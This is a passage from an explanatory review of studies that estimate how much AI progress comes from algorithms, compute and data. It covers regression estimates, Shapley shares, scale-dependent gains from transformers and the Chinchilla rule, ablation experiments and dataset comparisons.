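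Ho's more direct case study compares two OpenAI models. gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, an earlier version of the MMLU-Pro test. Ho uses the relationship between compute and scores among GPT models to convert this difference into an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year. The methods behind those GPT models also improved as the models grew, so the relationship probably overstates the benefit of compute and understates the efficiency gain. But the comparison involves only one pair of models and one test, and a developer can train a model to do especially well on this kind of test.

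### Data that would remove the bias

The most direct solution is to train models with methods from several different years, each at several levels of compute. Compute would then be uncorrelated with the quality of the method, and the results would show how much compute the old methods need to match the new ones. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this type, though at much smaller scales than those of leading models.

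A less demanding option is to estimate only the effect of compute under controlled conditions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by comparing models that share a training recipe. Researchers can then calculate the algorithmic quality of other models from their capabilities and compute, and track it over time. This avoids the trade-off between the exponent and the rate of progress, provided compute has the same effect under every recipe.

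The choice of models can still affect the estimated rate. It is substantially higher, around ninefold a year, when the analysis uses the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

Records that identify the developer would also help. Mertens and colleagues gave each major developer its own constant, so a company's lasting advantage does not count as an effect of compute. Differences between models from the same company can still cause bias, for example if the company uses its best new method only in its largest training run.

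Whitfill also proposes finding an instrument, something that changes how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their methods. An unexpected delay in chip deliveries might qualify. But if the delay also pushed developers to find more efficient methods, it would not isolate the effect of compute.

Ho and Whitfill later argued for more experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), because researchers who analyse published models cannot control which algorithms or data the developers used. Experimenters can control both, and their results could also show how much of the measured progress comes from better data. The main obstacle is cost, since testing whether an improvement still works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which only a few organisations can afford.

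## Dividing progress among compute, data and algorithms

A doubling time describes how fast algorithms improved, but not their share of the improvement in AI models. To estimate that share, Epoch used the fitted formulas in both studies to divide the improvement from an earlier model to a later one among larger training runs, more data and better algorithms. There is no single correct division, because in both formulas the effect of each factor depends on the levels of the others.

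An invented example with two factors shows the problem:

| | Old compute budget | New compute budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
| New method | 76% accuracy | 80% accuracy |

The total gain is 20 percentage points. If the developers increase compute first, compute adds 10 points and the new method adds the other 10. If they adopt the new method first, the method adds 16 points and compute adds 4. Compute's share of the gain is therefore 50% or 20%, depending on the order.

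The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages each factor's contribution across these orders. Here compute gets (10 + 4)/2, or 7 points, and the method gets (10 + 16)/2, or 13 points, which gives shares of 35% and 65%. With three factors there are six orders to average. Erdil and Besiroglu chose this rule because it is the only one that combines several desirable properties, such as shares that always add up to the whole gain and equal shares for two factors with identical effects. But it is a convention for sharing credit, and it weights all orders equally, including ones no developer would have followed.

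### Shares in image classification

Erdil and Besiroglu applied the rule to eleven pairs of well-known networks, including these six. BiT-L is a large Google network trained on far more images than ImageNet contains.

| From → to | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet → ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet → BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
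| AlexNet → ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 → ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 → BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Across all the pairs, algorithms account for about 25% to 70% of the gain and compute for 30% to 55%. Data accounts for 10% to 30% where the training set grew. In their summary, Erdil and Besiroglu round the overall split to 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data.

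The share of progress attributed to algorithms falls from 65% between AlexNet and ResNet-50 to 25% between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L. Part of the fall comes from data, which had no share in the first pair because both networks used the same number of images. With data left out, the algorithmic share still falls from 65% to 33%, because compute grew faster between the later networks. The fall does not show that research slowed down, since the formula assumes the same algorithmic progress every year.

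Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and a one-point gain is harder to achieve at 85% than at 65%, so the choice of scale could also affect the shares. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation in log-odds, which stretch the scale near 100%, and no share changed by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

The uncertainty in the coefficients matters more. The paper calculates the shares from the best-fitting coefficients alone and gives no intervals for them. If the yearly coefficient for compute were 0.08, which is well within its interval, instead of 0.159, the algorithmic share between AlexNet and ResNet-50 would fall from 65% to about 50%.

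### Shares in language models

Ho and colleagues divided the predicted fall in perplexity into the parts due to more parameters, more text and more efficient use of each. In the table below, "algorithms" combines the two efficiency gains. RNN stands for recurrent neural network, and the LSTM is an improved version of it.

| From → to | More parameters | More text | Algorithms | Algorithms, published version |
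|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) → LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% |
| RNN (2012) → Gopher (2021) | 48.4% | 29.8% | 21.8% | 21.7% |
| LSTM (2016) → transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 17.9% |
| Transformer (2018) → GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7% | 46.3% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Transformer (2018) → Gopher (2021) | 56.1% | 31.1% | 12.8% | 12.9% |

Across the paper's twelve pairs, algorithms account for about 5% to 40% of the gain, and larger models and training sets account for the rest. In the published version, Ho and colleagues call these shares illustrative only, because they too come from point estimates.

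The range combines pairs of models released one year apart with pairs released nine years apart. The lowest share, 5%, is for a pair released about a year apart, which left little time for algorithms to improve.

The switch from the LSTM to the transformer was one of the largest algorithmic changes in the field, so it is odd that the regression attributes only about a fifth of the improvement to algorithms. The regression represents a method only by its date, so the share for algorithms reflects two years of average progress, whatever researchers invented in those years.

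### Counting orders of magnitude

Ho and colleagues also used a simpler method, comparing how much algorithms and physical compute each added to effective compute between 2014, the year of the earliest model in their data with known training compute, and 2023. At the median estimate across their specifications, algorithms double effective compute every 7.5 months, which gives a gain of 2^14.4, or about 22,000-fold, over the nine years. (The 8.4 months of their original main estimate would give only about 7,400-fold.) They estimated that physical compute grew about a million-fold. Multiplying this by the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute.

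Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and each source's share of the total logarithm is a natural measure of its contribution:

| Source | Growth, 2014–2023 | Orders of magnitude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 22,000× | 4.3 | 42% |
| Physical compute | 1,000,000× | 6.0 | 58% |
| Both | 22,000,000,000× | 10.3 | 100% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the increase in physical compute. The increase is a million-fold in the text but 17-million-fold on a graph in the published version, and the trend the paper cites, a doubling roughly every six months, would give only 2^18, or about 260,000-fold. The text attributes slightly under two-thirds of the total growth to compute, which matches the 17-million-fold figure rather than the million-fold one. The three figures imply total growth of between 6 billion-fold and 370 billion-fold, but compute's share varies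 only from 56% to 62%.

The doubling time for algorithms affects the shares more. With a million-fold increase in compute, the algorithmic share would be 28% at the slow end of the original 95% interval and 55% at the fast end. Compute probably contributed more than algorithms, but the data are not conclusive.

#### Why the two methods disagree

The algorithmic share of 42% is at the top of the Shapley range for language models. Shapley averaging itself does not explain why the rest of the range is lower. Applied to the nine-year totals, it also gives algorithms 42% of the fall in loss if loss depends only on effective compute, with the exponent of about 0.025 implied by the fitted coefficients.

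The logarithmic and Shapley shares differ mainly because the logarithmic share describes an average trend, while the Shapley shares describe particular pairs of models. In an average year, physical compute would grow fourfold and algorithms would add a threefold gain, so algorithms would account for about 44% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Between the 2018 transformer and GPT-2, the Shapley share of algorithms was only 5%. The number of parameters and the amount of text must therefore have grown far more between these two models than in an average year.

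In the fitted formula, a tenfold gain from algorithms also reduces the loss less than a tenfold increase in parameters, because nearly all the estimated algorithmic progress works through the data term. A tenfold increase in text shrinks that term by about 9%, while a tenfold increase in parameters shrinks the parameter term by about 14%.

#### Warnings about the 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive and did not find even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They add that such a gain might not exist at any one scale, because some improvements, such as a particular tokeniser or choice of training settings, may stop helping as models grow, while others may help only large models.

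Ho and colleagues say their work gives no compelling evidence that combining all the modern methods could make an extremely small model perform like a much larger one. So the 22,000-fold gain does not mean that developers could match a 2014 model with 1/22,000 of its compute. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain the figure with training experiments.

### Faster than Moore's law, slower than training budgets

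Earlier studies, such as Hernandez and Brown's, often compared algorithmic progress with Moore's law. That comparison leaves out the growth in spending, so it can make algorithms look like the main source of progress. Moore's law brings only about a 23-fold gain over nine years. For training compute to grow a million-fold, developers also had to buy far more chips, use chips better suited to neural networks and train for longer.

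Ho and colleagues' results indicate that algorithms improved much faster than Moore's law, but that training compute grew faster still and probably accounts for more of the improvement in language models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, and cites a 2024 study for algorithmic gains of roughly two- to sixfold a year. At those rates, algorithms would account for 30% to 53% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

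### Does compute produce the algorithms?

Readers of a 2022 online post about the ImageNet study disagreed about what such shares imply for policy. One argued that even a permanent ban on training runs larger than current ones would at most about double the time to reach a given level of AI, because algorithms would keep improving. Another objected that researchers find better algorithms by spending compute on experiments, so the shares cannot be used to predict what would happen if compute stopped growing.

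The regressions can estimate how well a 2012 method would perform with 2022 compute, but the objection is correct that they cannot show which methods researchers would have found by 2022 if they had still been using 2012 computers. However, the first reader proposed banning only the largest runs. Researchers usually test ideas in many small runs and extrapolate the results, so this ban would leave most of their experiments untouched. The disagreement depends on how much compute those experiments need.

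Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which progress depends entirely on experimental compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ sets how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β sets how much harder further improvements become as methods get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That ratio stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run:

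growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithmic progress eventually slows by half. If it stops growing, the rate of algorithmic progress falls towards zero. Treating the 42% and 58% shares as separate causes would instead imply that algorithms keep improving at the same rate in both cases.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not researchers' time, limits progress, but they call this assumption contestable. In an appendix they add researchers to the model, and progress then depends on growth in both compute and researchers. Their experiments do not test the assumption, because they compare models of different sizes that developers trained with the same methods. This shows how training compute affects performance, but not how researchers find new methods.

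AI companies use a great deal of compute for research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies. The three companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, so their share of computing operations is probably smaller than their share of spending. The figures also don't measure how much of this compute the companies needed to make their discoveries.

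### What the innovations cost

The most direct evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. When an innovation's original paper gave enough information, Barnett estimated the total compute used in the paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

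| Innovation | Year | Compute used in experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Many innovations needed little compute to develop. The original transformer models were all trained on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without full training runs. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware, since a method for coordinating thousands of chips has to be tested on many chips.

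Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could have made under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Barnett concludes that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The results are good evidence that discoveries don't require training runs as large as the biggest of their time. Even the innovation that needed the most compute took less than training Chinchilla did.

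The trend over time gives the objection more support. Excluding the nine innovations with negligible compute, the compute used in experiments grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computing performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. Ten of the eleven innovations from before 2021 used less than 10^22 FLOP, compared with only one of the eight from 2024. A compute limit that would have allowed most of the early discoveries might therefore rule out most of the recent ones, unless researchers found ways to make them with less compute.

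The estimates also omit much of the compute behind each discovery, because Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers. This leaves out failed attempts, earlier work that the innovation built on and most later tests at larger scale. The totals are therefore lower bounds on the compute researchers used, but they could still exceed what researchers needed, since a team with less compute could have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones sooner.

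Barnett also counts all innovations as equally important. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the most valuable ones depend on large amounts of compute. On a model with about 165 million parameters, Josephson's team measured a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5 from combining three improvements that work at small scale. Josephson estimates a gain of 10 to 50 from the transformer at large scale, and infers that access to large-scale compute gives a significant research advantage.

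But discovering an innovation that helps most at large scale does not always require large experiments. The transformer is Josephson's main example of an advance that depends on compute, and its inventors needed only 4 × 10^19 FLOP for their reported experiments. Later developers used far more compute to find out how well it scaled. Extra compute may therefore matter more for learning which ideas are worth a large training run than for having the ideas.

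Better algorithms can also lead developers to use more compute. Ho and colleagues suggest that the transformer may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively. If so, some of the gain they attribute to larger training runs happened only because of a better algorithm.

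## What the measured gain consists of

Epoch's regressions can't show which inventions produced the measured gain. Other researchers have tried to find out by training small models with old and new methods. Their experiments suggest that most new techniques save little compute, that the transformer saves more as training runs grow, and that better training text matters a lot on some tests.

### The transformer

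Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution by adding a term to their regression that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same percentage. They estimated this reduction at 4.6%, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 7.0%. They then calculated how much less compute a transformer would need to match an older design. This compute-equivalent gain was 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7), equal to about two years of progress at the rate in their main estimate.

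This gain also depends on the regression's small exponents. They imply an exponent of about 0.025 for compute, which makes a 4.6% reduction in loss equivalent to using about 6.6 times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.05, the same reduction would be equivalent to using only 2.6 times as much.

The figure of 7.2 applies to a run of 10^25 FLOP and falls only to 6.6 at 10^22. The formula assumes that every transformer has the same percentage advantage, so this small change doesn't show that the advantage is nearly the same at every scale.

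Direct comparisons of translation systems give efficiency gains of 4-fold to 61-fold, depending largely on the older system. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports a 61-fold gain over a system from 2014, but only a 9-fold gain over a Google system from 2016. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, reports better English-to-French translation than any earlier single model, using less than a quarter of the previous best model's training compute.

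Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used figures from the same paper to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain. The upper figure comes from comparing one transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, with an ensemble that took 1.2 × 10^21. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, which takes a lot of compute for the accuracy it adds, so the comparison probably overstates the transformer's advantage over a single older network.

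### Smaller techniques

Gundlach and colleagues tested later techniques with ablation experiments, in which they replaced one part of a modern method with an older version and retrained the model. They used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
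|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation, instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Choice among common learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

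The combined gain from these changes was smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

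Their explanation is that the parts of a method suit one another. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than the Model T did, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the shortfall also depends on how they measure it. When they use individual training curves instead of fitted lines, the modern transformer's advantage over the retro one rises from 1.33 to 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

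Sanderson and colleagues ran similar tests on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and compared how quickly it reached the baseline's final loss.

| Change | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
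| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Here the product of the three separate gains is 3.65 in the smaller model and 1.92 in the larger one, close to the measured totals. Combining techniques therefore doesn't always lose most of their separate gains.

The combined gain from the three techniques at the top fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, although Sanderson and colleagues describe them as "compute-independent", meaning that they help at every scale. The other two are supposed to be "compute-dependent", with benefits that appear mainly in large runs. Both change the transformer's attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. They made the smaller model less efficient and barely changed the efficiency of the larger one.

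The differences may partly reflect noise. FlashAttention performs the same calculation faster, so its true gain in operations should be 1, not 1.06. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. It reached a lower loss than the baseline with either of the two attention changes, which means a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition. The experiments therefore support modest gains from individual techniques but provide little evidence of how those gains change with scale.

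### A gain that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of scale more directly. They trained modern transformers, retro transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. All the models used the same web text and tokeniser, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each design. For each design, they took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a curve of the form A × C^(−s), where C is compute.

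| Design | A | s |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the techniques added after 2017 save a similar proportion of compute throughout the tested range. The LSTM's loss falls more slowly. Setting its loss equal to the modern transformer's shows how the gap grows:

39.7 × C_LSTM^(−0.067) = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

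C is the transformer's compute, and C_LSTM is the compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer's performance. C_LSTM is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, so the gain, C_LSTM/C, is proportional to C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

The measured gain is 7.9 at a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible minimum, and 29 at a loss of 2.5. The irreducible minimum is 1.9, so a loss of 3.4 above it equals the 5.3 used in the ablations, which is why 7.9 appears in both experiments. The gain is about 77 when extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2017. This is somewhat higher than the translation results, which are for a different task.

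Earlier evidence on changing exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech data in which transformers also scaled better than LSTMs, but other studies found that exponents hardly differed between architectures or optimizers.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent change is how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Under their rule, the number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla, concluded in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate.

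For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives one with about 6 billion parameters trained on 370 billion tokens.

To calculate the gain, Gundlach and colleagues assume that Hoffmann's scaling law is correct. They use it to predict the loss under Kaplan's rule, then find how much compute the Chinchilla rule would need to reach the same loss. Their formula gives these gains:

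| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

The two rules recommend similar models around 10^19 FLOP, so following Kaplan's rule wasted little compute until training runs became much larger. Developers would not have noticed the problem in small experiments.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the formula gives a gain of 3.7 with Hoffmann's original constants and about 2.4 with Besiroglu and colleagues' later corrections. Both figures fall within the range of 2 to 4 that Ho and colleagues calculated for the largest models of their time. None of these calculations shows how many developers had followed Kaplan's rule.

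### Reconstructing the total

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate total progress up to 2023. They used a long-run trend for notable models to estimate the compute of a leading model that year at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, then extrapolated the LSTM and transformer curves to that level.

| Change | Gain in 2023 | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
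| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 2.6-fold gain from the other changes includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took that factor from published studies.

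The Chinchilla gain affects only how the total is divided. The experiments measured transformers with a good balance of parameters and text, and the researchers then adjusted the result to represent Kaplan's rule. Replacing the gain of 3.7 with the corrected 2.4 would raise the first factor from 352 to about 550.

The same method gives a much smaller total for small models. Multiplying the measured 7.9-fold gain at around 10^15 FLOP by rough published estimates of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenisers gives about 76. A developer with little compute would therefore have seen far less progress than the often-quoted 22,000-fold gain.

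The reconstructed 3,360-fold gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and the real discrepancy may be larger. Gundlach and colleagues date the 22,000-fold gain to 2012–2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014–2023. At the same rate of one doubling every 7.5 months, the gain for 2012–2023 would be about 200,000-fold, or 60 times the reconstructed total. Some of the difference could be progress made before 2017, since the LSTM used a training recipe from about that year and a modern optimizer. Better data and many small techniques could also contribute.

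Other authors often quote higher figures from the first version of the paper, which extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the 2025 frontier. According to a summary by MIT FutureTech, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for 91% of the gain at that scale.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses that version to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. From 2017 to 2025, the total gain was 21,400-fold for frontier models, whose compute kept growing, but only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Fixing compute lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, and most of the 155-fold gain comes from one change, the switch to transformers.

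Forethought also argues that the estimate of the scale-dependent share may be too low. One study estimates that mixture-of-experts models give a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and another estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree widely about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute, and neither supports treating it as a constant factor of 2.

### Progress relative to what?

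When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the older method used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with 4.1 times as much compute each time, and never improves the method. The transformer's efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because the runs get larger, but its gain over ordinary "dense" transformers stays at a factor of 2, so measured progress relative to them is zero.

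Both figures are correct. The 63% is how much further a developer still using LSTMs would fall behind each year, and the zero is how much the method itself has improved. A forecaster who projects the 63% forward would predict large savings for developers who already use transformers, although nothing in the example would produce those savings.

The size of the gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. On the published fits, an LSTM would need a few thousand times as much compute to match a dense transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the LSTM were the one trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a transformer could match it with a few hundred times less compute.

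In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of Epoch's method, which counts the transformer's growing advantage as continuing progress. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion about Epoch's method. If methods had stopped improving in 2018, the regression could in principle detect this, because later models would do no better than earlier ones of the same size trained on the same text. But the data combine small early LSTMs with large later transformers, and the preferred formula uses the same exponents for both. The regression therefore probably counts some of the transformer's advantage at scale as progress over time, though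 nobody has measured how much.

As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could combine factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better data. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend. The others are guesses made to fit the total, so they show only that Byrnes's account is possible.

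### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The LSTM runs used at most about 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the result. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860, a factor of 74. When they kept the curve's coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this also changes the predicted losses where they had measurements, so the narrower range is the fairer test.

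The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in all these tests. The general conclusion is therefore more secure than the figure of 3,360, as long as LSTMs scale worse than transformers.

Poor tuning could also have made LSTMs look worse. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. In their experiments, LSTMs learned from stretches of 32 tokens at a time and transformers from 128, which may have put the LSTMs at a disadvantage. But the short texts could have hidden part of the transformers' advantage, since transformers probably make better use of long contexts.

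In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho largely accepts the argument about scale, including its implications for his own study. He finds it hard to believe that new algorithms alone explain the fastest estimates. His own best guess for all stages of training is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although the two models came out less than six years apart and have fairly similar designs.

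But Ho is reluctant to rely on one paper that extrapolates so far. He also notes that AI systems had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains can't easily explain. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### Better data

The regressions can't separate better data from better algorithms. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data produced most of what researchers call algorithmic progress in recent years. Its main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

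Spending on training data supports the same conclusion. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, which Millidge estimates came mostly from AI developers. Their revenue shows how highly developers value the data, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge admits that the essay has no detailed evidence and rests largely on experience in the field.

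Millidge's argument is about models that do well on the tasks developers care about. Llama 2 might still predict old forum posts or spam better than those models do. Ho and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia and newspaper text, where training on artificial mathematics questions would help much less. Most of the models they studied had also trained on the benchmark's training text, which stayed the same from year to year. Better data is therefore a more plausible explanation for recent gains on tests than for the eight-month halving time.

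#### Old and new data with old and new methods

Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

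They trained combinations of the two with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, using the same tokeniser and context length throughout. Because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Better training recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
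| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

Patel and Han conclude that progress in recipes and progress in data are mostly independent. A fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each data collection explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But the compute savings do not multiply. Newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and the newer recipe a gain of 3.7, which would multiply to 44. The joint gain implied by their yearly figure of 1.57 is only about 15. With the 2025 data already in use, the newer recipe reduced the compute needed by a further factor of only about 1.25.

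A joint gain of 1.57 times a year means a doubling every 18 months, much slower than Epoch's estimate. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest change in Gundlach's reconstruction. Testing small models could also miss gains that appear only at larger scales. Patel and Han suggest that many new techniques matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable and affordable, a benefit that a test of compute efficiency at 10^19 FLOP would not detect.

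The choice of tests also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a later collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on OpenWebText, probably because the tests draw on knowledge found in ordinary web pages. Programming tests would presumably have favoured different data.

#### How much do datasets differ?

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared datasets at a larger scale in *DataComp-LM*, keeping the training method fixed. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 138 billion tokens from each dataset and averaged the scores on 22 tests, with random guessing counted as 0 and a perfect result as 100.

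| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 44.1 |

The four older datasets have similar scores. Doubling the amount of text from DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues' dataset, raised its score from 44.1 to 48.9. If doubling the text has a similar effect with the other datasets, the difference between C4 and RefinedWeb is smaller than the gain from doubling compute. Gundlach and colleagues likewise conclude from the study that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

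The DCLM-Baseline dataset was a much larger improvement. A model trained on 280 billion of its tokens scored five points higher than Llama 2 7B on the MMLU test and used a seventh of the compute to train. But the two models scored almost the same on the 22-test average.

Most of the improvement came from a small program that scored each document and kept the top 10%. Li and colleagues trained it to recognise good text from examples of questions with helpful answers, including posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. When they used Wikipedia as the example of good text instead, the average score fell from 41.0 to 35.7. "High-quality" data may therefore partly mean text that resembles the tests. Leaked test questions did not explain the gain on the two tests they checked, because removing the overlaps they found did not lower the scores.

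#### Filtering at larger scales

The benefit of filtering may shrink as compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of about 670 million tokens of raw web text, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of it. They trained models of different sizes on the raw text and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times. The raw text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training.

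Poor text can waste a small model's limited capacity. A large model can learn something useful even from poor text, and a strict filter leaves it with too little training text. Mohri and colleagues found that even adding web pages with shuffled words eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model.

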